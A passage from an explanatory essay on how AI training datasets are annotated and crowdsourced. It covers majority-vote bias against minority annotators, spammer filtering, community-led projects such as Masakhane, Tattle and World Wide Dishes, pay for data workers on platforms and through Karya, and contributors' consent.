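*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a check that relies on agreement between workers instead. Eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each Reddit submission's position on Brexit. Agreement was lower than expected, and the researchers found that several prolific workers weren't reading the text. They then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven, discarded the labels of anybody below 25% and had the affected submissions labelled again. The rule probably removed few sincere dissenters, because the threshold was lenient and workers were identifying somebody else's position, not giving their own. But it would also have missed a worker who answered "neither" every time without reading, because most submissions took neither side.

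Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether checks like this remove the right people. They needed datasets that still contained known spammers, and found only two suitable ones among the 22 they considered. In the first, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers had answered 16 questions about their experience of the work. The original researchers had used other quality checks to identify spammers, marking 15% of participants in the first dataset and 19% in the second.

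Fleisig and colleagues ranked the participants by three common measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores. In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers, none of the measures classified spammers more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. In the harmful language data, two measures helped a little, and removing only 2–4% of annotators gave the best results. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. Removing more moved the average label away from the average among genuine annotators and generally made the answers less varied.

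The measures failed because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A sincere annotator with unusual opinions can therefore look more suspicious than a spammer who always picks the most common answer. Two datasets are too few to show how often this happens, but both covered opinions, where it would do the most damage.

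### Confirming an item or supplying one

The form of the question matters as much as the scoring. A requester can show people a prepared item and ask them to confirm, reject or rate it (a closed task), or ask them what they know (an open task).

Suppose a requester takes 100 supposedly Cameroonian dishes from the web and asks people in Cameroon to mark the real ones. If 20 are wrong, the annotators can remove them, leaving an accurate list of 80. But because the task is closed, they can't add a dish that the web never recorded, however many of them know it. Only an open task, in which annotators supply their own answers, can uncover what the requester didn't know to ask about. This difference is largest for communities with few written records, because a list prepared from those records will omit the most.

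Closed tasks are becoming more common as models produce the first labels. *The Consensus Trap* reviewed 346 papers and found a shift from people labelling data to people checking a model's labels. This causes anchoring, in which a suggestion biases later judgements towards it. Workers more readily confirm a plausible suggestion because rejecting it takes more thought. When a model generates millions of items, people can check only a sample.

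World Wide Dishes mostly asked open questions, and SPICE, a dataset of stereotypes in India, similarly asked people to write down stereotypes they knew. But with open questions, two people may describe one dish under different names, and somebody has to translate and sort the answers. People also tend to mention what comes to mind first, which may be a famous dish that is already covered on the web. Closed questions are quicker to answer on a phone and can remind people of things they would have forgotten.

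The answers to a closed question also depend on who is asked. *The Consensus Trap* cites research in which people from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might call them representative. A project can combine open and closed questions by asking an open question first and then having other members of the community review the answers. It can also include people who can't write. Some projects have let farmers who can't read give their labels aloud.

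### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a requester draws five annotators at random from a large pool to decide by majority vote whether a post is offensive. A share *p* of the pool belongs to a group whose members all find it offensive, while everybody else finds it harmless. The group's view becomes the label only if at least three of the five belong to the group. The probability of this is

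P = Σ (k = 3 to 5) C(5,k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of five. When *p* is 0.1, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001. The group therefore prevails on about 0.9% of such posts, or nine in a thousand.

| Group's share of the pool | Panels with at least one group member | Final labels that match the group's view |
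|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |

A group with a tenth of the pool has at least one member on 41% of the panels, so its view appears in the raw data far more often than in the final labels. Larger panels make the group's view even less likely to prevail, because they resemble the pool more closely and the group is a minority there. A group with 30% of the pool has a majority on 22% of panels of three, 16% of panels of five and only 8% of panels of eleven.

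The same arithmetic explains why requesters like majority voting. If five annotators each independently misread a photograph 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But voting removes considered minority judgements as effectively as careless mistakes, and the votes alone don't show which it has removed.

The calculation assumes that the requester draws annotators independently, that every vote counts equally, that there are only two answers and that the group is unanimous. Real projects break most of these assumptions. The pool contains only people who can join the platform, so a group that makes up 30% of a country may be 10% of its annotators. A few workers may label most of the items, or many workers may follow the same guide.

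Groups aren't unanimous either. If a share *a* of the group and a share *b* of outsiders call the post offensive, *p* in the formula is replaced by an effective share, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the group makes up 30% of the pool, no outsiders agree with it, and half its members say the post is inoffensive because they think the requester wants that answer, the effective share falls to 15%. The group's chance of prevailing then drops from 16% to under 3%. For a group with 10% of the pool, persuading another tenth of outsiders adds nine times as much to the effective share as persuading another tenth of the group.

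### Mistakes and informed dissent

In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) argue that before collecting any labels, requesters should decide how much annotators' own judgement matters. "Ground truth" is the machine learning term for the labels that developers treat as correct. Denton and colleagues propose that lived experience can count as expertise, as medical training does for someone labelling scans. For example, women experience more sexual harassment online than men, and women who have experienced online abuse are more likely than men to identify it as abuse.

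This kind of expertise doesn't always match demographic categories. Denton and colleagues cite one study in which labels from feminist and anti-racist activists produced better hate speech models. In another, annotators needed to know the local language and gang activity to interpret images that gang-involved young people in Chicago had posted on Twitter. A requester who recruited only by race or gender could miss both kinds of knowledge.

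They advise requesters to consider publishing each annotator's answer alongside the combined label. But they make an exception for datasets that record a platform's rules, where a requester may want annotators to set their experience aside. This is a large exception, since much commercial moderation work applies a company's policy, and it might have covered Gonzalo's task. If it did, the labels would show what the company prohibits, and a developer shouldn't use them as evidence of what people find hateful.

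### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest change is to keep every label, so that later users can combine them in other ways. This works best with light filtering, given what Fleisig and colleagues found about removing unusual annotators. But it only postpones the decision about which answers count, since a developer can download every individual answer and still discard the smallest groups before training. *The Consensus Trap* cites research in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities during data preparation by dropping categories with few people in them.

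Another approach is to report or predict answers for each group separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that predicts how annotators from different demographic groups will rate an item. On the toxicity dataset, which had the most demographically diverse annotators and low agreement among them, it outperformed the other models for every group. But in some other datasets, differences between individuals may have mattered more than differences between groups, in which case an average for each group would also be misleading.

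Weighting lets some annotators' views count for more. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models how toxicity judgements vary with the annotator's group and the group the text targets, then weights these perspectives by context. It reports more context-sensitive judgements and smaller disparities between groups. The choice of weights can change many results. *The Consensus Trap* describes jury learning, in which a developer chooses the demographic make-up of a simulated panel, and changing the panel altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

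Weighting votes also shifts power openly. If one member of the targeted group sits on a panel of five, that person's vote must count for more than four ordinary votes to outvote the other four, who then no longer affect the outcome. This may be right when the panel is judging a slur against that person's community, but in a top-down project the requester decides when it applies.

Requesters can also choose annotators by identity from the start. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific to judge posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post for toxicity from 1 to 5. Random recruitment would rarely have produced such panels. If a group makes up 2% of a pool, about 90% of random panels of five contain none of its members.

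Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. Excluding insiders can therefore cause errors in either direction. A moderation system that follows outsiders' judgements might leave up an insult aimed at Asian people while removing posts that LGBTQ+ people consider harmless, including some of their own that use reclaimed slurs.

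Suvarna and colleagues settle whose view prevails by treating the insiders' score as the correct answer. But three people then stand in for all women or all Muslims, and combining their ratings into one score hides disagreement among them. The researchers began with machine-generated posts about 13 groups and chose eight, partly because Prolific had enough members of those eight. Smaller groups are the most likely to lose a majority vote and the hardest to recruit for a panel of their own.

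Annotators can also discuss an item before settling on a label. *The Consensus Trap* cites Wikibench, which lets communities discuss unclear cases in threads, and research in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71%. Discussion among local experts can bring out context that a vote doesn't record. But it takes longer, and confident or senior people may dominate it, so a quiet minority could fare no better than in a vote.

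### Speakers as researchers

In all these alternatives, the requester still decides what to ask. Masakhane, the African-language translation project, goes furthest in letting the community decide. Suvarna and colleagues cite it and Queer in AI as examples of collectives whose community participation can produce datasets and models that better reflect marginalised people's experiences.

In the Masakhane project, speakers of African languages are the researchers and authors. They can choose what to work on, collect or translate text, train a translation system and judge its output. Nekoto and colleagues reported in 2020 that the project had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Some participants had no formal research training.

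A worker who rates translations on a platform can mark a sentence as bad, but a Masakhane researcher can also find out why the system produced it, change the training data, test the system again and publish the result. The researcher has the authority to act on the error without having to persuade a client that it exists.

Authority over the task and its answers belongs to the people who take part, who need time, an internet connection and an interest in language technology. A speaker of the same language who has none of these gains no control when a compatriot becomes an author. The gatekeeper objection matters more in a project like this than in an ordinary labelling job because participants decide more on other people's behalf. Authorship is also worth more to a student who hopes for an academic career than to a market trader who could supply equally good translations.

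### From consultation to veto

Many projects claim to involve communities but give them nowhere near this much control. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn that organisations can use people's involvement to support aims they have already settled on. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this criticism came largely from inside companies that build machine learning systems. Sloane and colleagues similarly cautioned against "participation-washing" and extractive forms of community involvement.

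Birhane and colleagues support participation, but they describe a history in which it wasn't always meant to benefit participants. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed participatory methods to give workers more control over wages and how tasks were allocated. In the same decades, large American companies adopted participatory design mainly to improve office products and cut costs, whether or not participants benefited. Earlier, in British colonial Africa in the 1920s, administrators enforced their rules through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy.

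Broad participation doesn't by itself show that workers helped design the task or decide which answers counted. The team behind ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled images, used more than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries, but the workers' task was to filter and check the images.

Birhane and colleagues also discuss Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, which ranks projects from extractive to empowering. A simpler scale for datasets has four levels, from lowest to highest: people only follow instructions, the requester consults them but can ignore them, they share the decision, or they hold a veto. A project can give people different levels of power over its questions and its answers, as the table shows.

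| Project | Participants' say over the questions | Participants' say over the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Face labelling in Sofia | None | None; the client settles doubts |
| Vehicle counting in Buenos Aires | They propose categories, which the client can reject | The client has the final say |
| Sri Lankan toxicity ratings | None; developers design only the games | None; Google holds the answer key |
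| Toxicity ratings by Suvarna and colleagues | None | Insiders' combined rating counts as correct |
| World Wide Dishes | Shared with the organisers | Shared; nobody rules on the true version of a dish |
| Masakhane | Speakers choose as researchers | Speakers judge the results |

The charge is strongest against projects in the upper rows when they are presented as community-led. It is weaker against World Wide Dishes, where contributors asked for changes and got them. Contributors also changed the labels in an online-abuse dataset from Tattle, an Indian technology group. A good test of such a project is whether participants ever got the organisers to do something unplanned.

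Giving a community more power over a dataset doesn't always improve the dataset or benefit the community. There is little need, for example, for a community vote on how to outline a damaged car door. A respected local organisation with a veto could also use it to keep out a minority within the community. Even limited influence can be useful. The insiders in the toxicity study had no say over the questions, but without their ratings the dataset would have recorded only outsiders' views of the posts. Birhane and colleagues add that participation can't replace regulation or democratic government, since a system also affects people who had no part in building it.

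Few of these projects give participants a collective veto. Any worker can decline a task, but the requester can usually offer it to someone else and continue the project, and many workers can't afford to refuse. Carolina, a Venezuelan platform worker whom Miceli and Posada interviewed, preferred the best-paid tasks but had to accept whatever was available to earn enough to withdraw any money.

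## Who is paid, and who works for nothing?

Top-down projects usually pay their contributors, though often very little, while many bottom-up projects pay nothing. Contributors' freedom to refuse a task depends partly on how badly they need the money.

### Minimum wages on the platforms

Few platforms can show that their workers earn the minimum wage. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gave 16 online work platforms a score out of ten. Only four got the point for paying at least the local minimum wage: ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated. These four mainly sell freelance services or translation, and none of the platforms best known for data labelling got the point.

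For work at a fixed price per task, a platform passes Fairwork's minimum wage test if at least 85% of its workers earn the minimum after costs, so some may earn less. Elharefa had only recently adopted its minimum wage policy, and Fairwork says the policy's practical effect on workers still needs checking. A platform that failed may pay better than its score indicates, because Fairwork withholds a point when it doesn't find enough evidence. Appen did supply evidence of a minimum wage policy, but it couldn't get credit for it without first earning the point for paying workers on time for everything they complete.

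| Platform used for data work | Score out of 10 | Point for paying on time for all completed work | Point for paying the local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No |
| Appen | 3 | No | No |
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | 2 | No | No |
| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| Microworkers | 0 | No | No |
| Mechanical Turk (since closed) | 0 | No | No |

Fairwork also surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. About 31% said they had gone unpaid, and 38% said they had been paid late. Online work was the main source of income for 58%, but only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. The sample wasn't representative and included freelancers such as translators, so these figures don't measure how often data workers in particular go unpaid. When Fairwork asked which right mattered most, a third of the 448 people who answered chose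 the local minimum wage, and 18% chose payment for all completed work.

### What a piece rate leaves out

Most platforms pay a piece rate, meaning a fixed amount for each task. To find the piece rate that matches a minimum wage, Fairwork takes the number of tasks an average worker finishes in an hour (A) and divides it by 1.2 to allow for less experienced workers. It then divides the local minimum hourly wage (M) by the result:

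fair piece rate = M ÷ (A ÷ 1.2)

Suppose the minimum wage is $3 an hour and an average worker labels 60 images in that time. The fair rate is 6 cents an image, so a newcomer who labels 50 images an hour earns $3. But the formula leaves out the time people spend looking for tasks, which Fairwork assesses separately. If the newcomer spends 20 minutes of every hour searching, their hourly earnings fall to $2. If the requester then rejects one image in ten, they fall to $1.80, which is 40% below the minimum wage even though the piece rate is fair under the formula.

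Alejandra, a Peruvian graduate whose name Fairwork changed, spent six to nine hours a day on Appen's platform, including unpaid training and qualification tests, and aimed to make $10 to $15. That target works out at between $1.10 and $2.50 an hour, and on some days she made only $1 or $3. She got alerts for tasks that had gone by the time she reached her computer, because so many other people wanted them. She checked her phone constantly and sometimes worked until after 2 a.m. In September 2024, the morning after she had earned her daily limit of $30, she found her account on a client's system no longer worked. Four months after Appen began investigating, she still didn't know why.

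Some platforms have cut unpaid time. Remotasks told Fairwork that its piece rates now include an allowance for loading and reading a task. Prolific pays people for answering screening questions. Appen says it is moving to tests that qualify a worker for a whole level of difficulty, so that workers won't have to take an unpaid test for every project.

Rejection is harder to fix because the requester has a financial interest in the decision. Without safeguards, a requester can reject good labels, keep them and pay nothing. Under Fairwork's guidelines, workers should get a reason and a chance to redo the work, a neutral third party should settle disputes, and requesters shouldn't be able to use work they have rejected. Many workers don't know what protection they already have. In the survey, 40% were unaware of any appeal process.

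Workers' earnings can depend more on how many tasks are available than on the rate of pay. Raymond and colleagues found that a large share of the Egyptian workers they surveyed had earned less than $10 in three months. This is weak evidence about hourly pay, since a worker could earn $10 in one well-paid afternoon and then find no more tasks. They also report that the platforms' allocation software disadvantages less experienced workers, which makes it harder for newcomers to gain experience.

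### Hourly pay

Estimates of hourly pay are patchy, and several are old. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) used a browser extension to log workers' tasks and earnings between 2014 and 2017. Its results supported earlier surveys in which workers reported typically earning $1 to $6 an hour. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2021 International Labour Organization estimate that data workers earned $3.30 an hour, compared with $7.60 for online freelancers.

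Pay in labelling companies can be lower still. Manu Chopra, who later co-founded the Indian data company Karya, visited one in Mumbai some time before 2021 and found men labelling images for 30 rupees an hour, just under 40 US cents. Chopra told TIME in 2023 that the going rate for the data was at least ten times that. TIME had also reported that some Kenyans who worked on ChatGPT's data for the outsourcing company Sama earned less than $2 an hour. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes 1,200 rupees an hour as about ten times the industry rate in India, which puts the usual rate at roughly 120 rupees, or $1.35.

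The newer firms that recruit experts advertise far higher pay. Mercor's reported payments average about $133 a day for each contractor, but that average covers lawyers, doctors and students in several countries, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them earns. La Libre's *Indian Workers Fuel AI Training* (2026) describes Rampreet, a 23-year-old computer science graduate who checked an AI's mathematical answers for Mercor. The company had advertised about $100 an hour in India, and Rampreet made roughly $280 a month. Rampreet could have earned a high hourly rate by working only a few hours, but workers can't plan a household budget without knowing how many hours they will get.

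### Credit, authorship and a cause

Volunteer projects offer rewards other than money. Masakhane's participants become authors of research papers, and SEA-VL awards points towards co-authorship. World Wide Dishes offered contributors public credit and a chance to improve how AI systems represent their food.

Hall and colleagues would have preferred to pay everyone who contributed a dish, but cite a lack of funding and the difficulty of sending money to people in so many places. The second problem may have been harder to solve. If each of the 765 dishes took half an hour to describe, contributors worked about 380 hours, which would have cost about $1,900 at $5 an hour. Many research groups could find that much, but they would have to send a few dollars each to people in many countries, some of whom can't use PayPal.

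Paying the ambassadors for recruiting, translating and checking would have cost much more, and Hall and colleagues describe no such payment. The organisers, who also served as ambassadors, were involved for seven to twelve months. Most of them became authors of the paper, and the team later promoted two more ambassadors to organiser in recognition of their commitment. Hall and colleagues now advise other projects to create formal roles for ambassadors and support them properly.

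The project did receive support for its computing from Google and OpenAI schemes for researchers. Small projects often find it easier to get free computing from a technology company than cash to pay the people who supply their data, partly because a company can give away spare capacity cheaply.

### Is it exploitation?

Critics object that volunteer projects take free labour from people who are poorer than those who will profit from it. A company can use a public dataset to improve a product and then sell it to the community that supplied the data. Researchers gain too, since a dataset can lead to publications, grants and jobs.

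Hall and colleagues share some of this unease. Most of their contributions came from Africa, and they think this may be because of Ubuntu, an African philosophy of family and unity that encourages people to help with a common project. It may also be because Africans increasingly see AI systems leaving them out and feel an urgent need to act. Ambassadors had encouraged that feeling by showing people how poorly search engines and AI systems represented their food. The researchers worry about presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", because more data won't undo the discrimination that kept African cultures out of the record. Some ambassadors also felt that they might be exploiting people's goodwill.

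The organisers' main defence is that they were honest with people beforehand about how much work there would be, why they wanted the data and what they planned to do with it. Besides the cost, they avoided hiring professional data workers because those workers' livelihoods depend on contributing, whereas a volunteer who loses interest can stop without losing income. Some participants also had their own goals. The Nigerian ambassador, for example, wanted Africans to help build AI systems and have a say in whose perspectives shape them.

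These are good replies to the charge that the project tricked or pressured people, but they don't answer the complaint about who profits. Someone can understand the terms, agree to them, and still give away something valuable to a much richer organisation. How much this matters depends on how much the person gives. Describing one family recipe is a small favour, but spending months on a project as an ambassador is a job. The six people who supplied more than a fifth of the dataset averaged over 25 dishes each, which at half an hour a dish is more than twelve hours of unpaid work.

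Unpaid work also favours people who can afford to do it, so a project meant to include poorer people may lose some of them by not paying. Paying everyone would help, but it could attract people who submit careless entries for the money, and the project would then need some of the checks that make platforms unpleasant to work for.

### Tattle's experiment with expert pay

Tattle, an Indian technology group, builds datasets that help software detect online abuse in Indian languages. It treats people who have experienced or responded to such abuse as experts and pays them accordingly. Srravya Chandhiramowuli worked with Tattle from April to December 2024, helped it develop principles for pay and governance, and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. Her study is unusually detailed, though contributors may have been reluctant to complain about their pay to someone working with Tattle.

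One of the datasets is a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each is and what makes it harmful. In April 2024, eight to ten people from four feminist media organisations met online for an hour a week to add words and label them in a shared spreadsheet. Tattle paid the organisations, not the individuals. The contributors pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work, and suggested adding "profession" to the existing categories, which included caste, religion and gender.

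The other dataset contains 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether a language model responds safely to dangerous or hateful requests. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, funded it as a pilot. Tattle invited 23 people who used Hindi every day, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. Tattle had chosen hate as one subject, and the group chose sex-related crimes as the other. The group then argued that the dataset should focus on sexual violence rather than on what the law counts as a crime.

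Writing hateful prompts can be distressing, so Tattle limited how long people spent on it. It held six 90-minute online workshops, no more than one a week, and contributors could open the documents only during the sessions. A mental health service offered them counselling from therapists trained to deal with trauma. People worked in small groups, and those who disliked typing into a shared document could talk about cases they knew while others turned the discussion into prompts. A platform that paid by the prompt would not have paid the people who only talked.

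Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees an hour, or 1,800 rupees a workshop, whatever their profession. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so when the project ended it shared out the remaining money as an extra 932 rupees for each workshop attended. This brought the total to 2,732 rupees a workshop, or about 1,820 rupees ($20) an hour.

Most contributors were satisfied and said they cared more about the purpose than the money. One, an assistant professor at an engineering college, described the payment as a gift or prize but acknowledged that people with less money might see it differently. An author and technology policy consultant who had contributed to an earlier Tattle project declined to join this one because the pay was too low. A rate that is generous for a freelancer with little work can be too low for a consultant who could spend the time with a client.

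### What fair pay costs

A ceiling on what Tattle paid contributors is easy to work out. If all 23 people had attended all six workshops, the bill would have been

23 × 6 × 2,732 = 377,016 rupees

which is about $4,200, or roughly 190 rupees ($2.10) for each of the 2,000 prompts. Real attendance was lower. If people came to four workshops on average, for example, the cost was about 126 rupees a prompt. At the usual industry rate of 120 rupees an hour, full attendance would have cost just 12 rupees a prompt. None of these figures covers counselling, planning or staff, and Tattle's own team wrote some of the prompts.

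Tattle learned that its bid looked expensive and concluded that nobody was likely to fund a larger dataset made the same way, though MLCommons may have had other reasons for starting with a pilot. Contributor pay alone doesn't seem prohibitive. The MLCommons safety test covers 12 types of hazard, and 1,000 prompts for each would cost at most about 2.3 million rupees, or $25,000, at Tattle's rates. A funder might still object that machine-translating English prompts would cost almost nothing, but Tattle argues that translated prompts miss the slurs, stereotypes and local references that Indian users actually encounter.

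Competition makes it hard for other suppliers to follow Tattle's example. A data worker with almost ten years' experience had recently founded a labelling company, and told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that new firms quote very low prices to win contracts. A company that pays its workers more has to charge more, and then loses the contracts. Tattle can avoid this because it does not aim to become a commercial data supplier.

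Contributors were less interested in running the datasets than in contributing to them. Tattle wanted to know who should decide on licences, future updates and access for social media companies. Most contributors thought these decisions were outside their expertise and should be left to Tattle. Some journalists had faced physical violence and didn't consider online abuse their biggest problem, and one asked why Tattle was trying to solve it at all. Contributors who did express a view mostly favoured giving platforms the data free if it would protect even a few more people. One called this unfair but said that women, queer people and trans people had always lived with that reality. Only one contributor, who had worked with Tattle as a researcher, pressed for more independence and control over licensing.

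Good pay and a real say over the labels didn't make contributors want to govern the data. Their reluctance may be reasonable, since a social worker helping victims of domestic violence has little to gain from meetings about licences. But it leaves Tattle making decisions for people who may later disagree.

### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya tries to pay workers well and give them a share of later sales, on a much larger scale. It began as a research project at Microsoft and became a non-profit in 2021. Clients commission data, such as recordings of spoken Kannada, and people in India produce it on their phones. Karya is closer to top-down crowdsourcing than Tattle is because clients generally decide what data they want, although workers have helped design some of its projects.

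When Karya opened its app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya then began working with local charities, which give access codes to people according to their income and background. In 2023, TIME reported that Chandrika, a teacher, had earned 2,570 rupees ($31) for about six hours of reading aloud. That was nearly as much as she made from a month of teaching after bus fares. She was due a further 50% once Karya had checked the recordings.

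Karya's minimum was then $5 an hour, almost 20 times the Indian minimum wage. NDTV reported in February 2026 that rates ran from 450 rupees (about $5) an hour for basic tasks to $25 for difficult language work. These are good rates, but most people get only a few hours of work. Karya says that by July 2026 it had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 each, which is less than a day's work at $5 an hour. The average includes people who signed up but may never have completed a task, so active workers earn more. The workers Karya profiles on its website have earned between $535 and $2,762.

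Karya doesn't claim to offer a living. Co-founder Vivek Seshadri described it to Marketplace as gig work, and in 2023 Karya capped each person's total earnings at $1,500 to make room for others. It must have relaxed that limit since, because one of the profiled workers has earned far more. The change may be sensible, since Karya says its top 1% of earners differ from the rest in having continuous access to work, not in their education. Spreading the work thinly may therefore prevent people from moving on to better-paid tasks.

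Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, based on incomes that workers reported themselves. The figure is hard to interpret because Karya says that 72% of workers previously had no income of their own, and a percentage rise from zero is undefined.

The best independent evidence addresses a different question, which is whether women outside the labour force will take up data work if they can do it at home. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) describes a randomised trial in 1,670 households in West Bengal that offered these women short-term jobs on Karya's platform. When the job was in an office, 15% took it up, compared with 48% when it let them work at home, choose their hours and look after children while they worked. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that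 69% of the women had never worked for pay.

The trial is good evidence that home-based work reaches women whom office work would exclude. It doesn't test whether Karya pays more than its competitors, raises incomes in the long term or distributes royalties. Karya's website describes the result as a threefold increase in women taking "formal jobs", which is too strong a term for short-term gig work. Most of the other research the site lists examines how well AI models work in Indian languages, and a second trial, on attitudes to gender equality, hasn't been published yet.

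Royalties are the most unusual part of Karya's offer and the hardest to check. TIME reported that Karya would share all the revenue from reselling a dataset among the people who made it, according to the hours they worked. Karya promises more broadly that workers own their data and earn royalties whenever anyone uses it. Its published results include total wages but not total royalties.

Sharing the money among many people also makes each payment small. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) says that nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects. If a dataset with that many contributors sold for $100,000, they would receive about $2 each on average. Vaani's contributors may have nothing to share, because Karya has released the data publicly and developers can use it without buying it. Free release helps researchers and small companies build tools for neglected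 languages, but it removes the resale income that royalties depend on. Workers on such a project rely on their wages, but they receive these whether or not anyone uses the data.

### Who else earns

Intermediaries take part of what the requester pays. TIME described Indian data companies that pay workers close to the legal minimum and sell to foreign clients at a large mark-up. Part of the mark-up has to cover managers, offices and checking the work. Freelance platforms, some of which now offer data work, charge commission instead. A Kenyan worker told Fairwork that Fiverr takes 20% of every transaction and holds the rest for 14 days.

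Karya has tried to remove the incentive to take a larger cut. Its for-profit arm must pass any profits to its non-profit arm, and when TIME visited, grants covered the salaries of all 24 full-time staff. Donations therefore help pay for a service that some of the world's richest technology companies use. Donors may consider this worthwhile because more of the clients' money reaches poor workers, but it also means Karya's wages don't show what a company could pay if it had to cover all its own costs.

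Model makers stand to gain the most, because they can use a dataset repeatedly and sell the resulting product to millions of people. A wage gives contributors no share in that later income, but royalties do, and so can licence fees that go back to a community. Tattle has considered charging social media companies for its slur list and sharing the money with the people who built it. It hasn't decided, partly because charging might discourage the companies from using the list to protect the people it was made for.

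## What do contributors consent to?

Developers can put people's words, pictures or voices into a dataset without asking them, under terms they accepted when joining a platform, or after they agreed to join a particular project. These practices differ most in what people learn beforehand about how others will use their data.

### Scraping, general terms and named projects

People usually don't know when a developer scrapes their pages. To train its GPT-2 language model, OpenAI gathered 8 million documents by following links on Reddit that had at least three net upvotes. Readers' votes for a link did not show that the page's author agreed to its use in training. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, call such collection "laissez-faire" and note that nobody screened the documents for private data.

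*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had the choice. One interviewee, Maddie, assumed that developers were probably using her data, but she had no say in whether they did.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't always require consent. A company can sometimes process personal data because it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), AI developers often rely on this ground, although its use for training is legally contested. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed to seek a change that would write this use into the GDPR. The change isn't yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation"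 and objects that it would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company.

A platform's general terms at least give people something to read and a chance to refuse, but people usually accept them before anyone knows which projects will use the data. Sabrina, another interviewee in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, could keep her data work out of AI systems only by withdrawing it altogether. Falen, who labels distressing mental health conversations, could turn down a session and get an easier one. That is a valuable protection, but it doesn't let her control who uses her labels.

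World Wide Dishes asked contributors to consent to a specific project. Its full consent form explained that the organisers would use the dish data to build a test for AI systems, publish the results and share the data anonymously with other researchers.

| Practice | What people learn about later uses | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Usually nothing | Keep material offline, or object afterwards where the law allows |
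| General terms | Broad kinds of use | Stay off the platform, or withdraw their work |
| Named project | The purpose, the organisers and the planned outputs | Decline to take part |

Even a named project can't describe every later use. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that someone who lets a developer train on their writing can't know how their style might appear in future AI text, because even the system's designers can't predict it. This casts doubt on whether such consent is specific and informed, as the GDPR requires. The problem is smaller for a test dataset, whose purpose is narrower, but other people can reuse a public dataset for other purposes. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers can train models on decades of public brain data that participants gave for different studies. Somebody who downloads World Wide Dishes could likewise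 train a model on it, even if a licence forbids this.

### Translated but not understood

World Wide Dishes first showed contributors the entire consent form that Oxford's ethics board had approved. Ambassadors who tested the website warned that people could translate the form into their own languages but still not understand it. Hall and colleagues had to explain some terms, including "cookies", whose literal translation would be misleading on a website about food.

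Translating the form helps only if readers already know what its terms refer to. "Ethics review board" and "personally identifiable information" are familiar terms in a university, but someone who has never dealt with either gains little from reading them in translation. The organisers tried to help by comparing an AI benchmark to an exam and explaining what a secure database was. But the form had eight sections, with links to further pages, and contributors had to get through it before they reached the first question about food.

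After the ambassadors objected, the organisers designed a condensed page on the project's purpose, procedures and privacy protections, with a link to the full form. This probably protects contributors better, since they are more likely to read a short page. However, Hall and colleagues don't report checking what contributors understood. They could have asked a few people to explain in their own words what would happen to their entry.

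Many contributors also heard about the project from a friend or relative before they saw a consent form. They thought they were agreeing partly to what this ambassador had promised them. Hall and colleagues advise researchers to examine such promises as carefully as the form.

### When one person can't decide for everyone

Some contributors phoned their grandmothers for recipes. The contributors had agreed to the project's terms, but their grandmothers may never have heard of those terms. This hardly matters for an ordinary stew, but it would matter a great deal for a ceremony that a community keeps private, because one member's consent to publication would override everyone else's wishes.

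Data can also expose people who contributed nothing. If enough members of a group publish recordings labelled with their identity, a developer can train software to look for the same traits in anybody's voice, including the voices of people who refused to take part.

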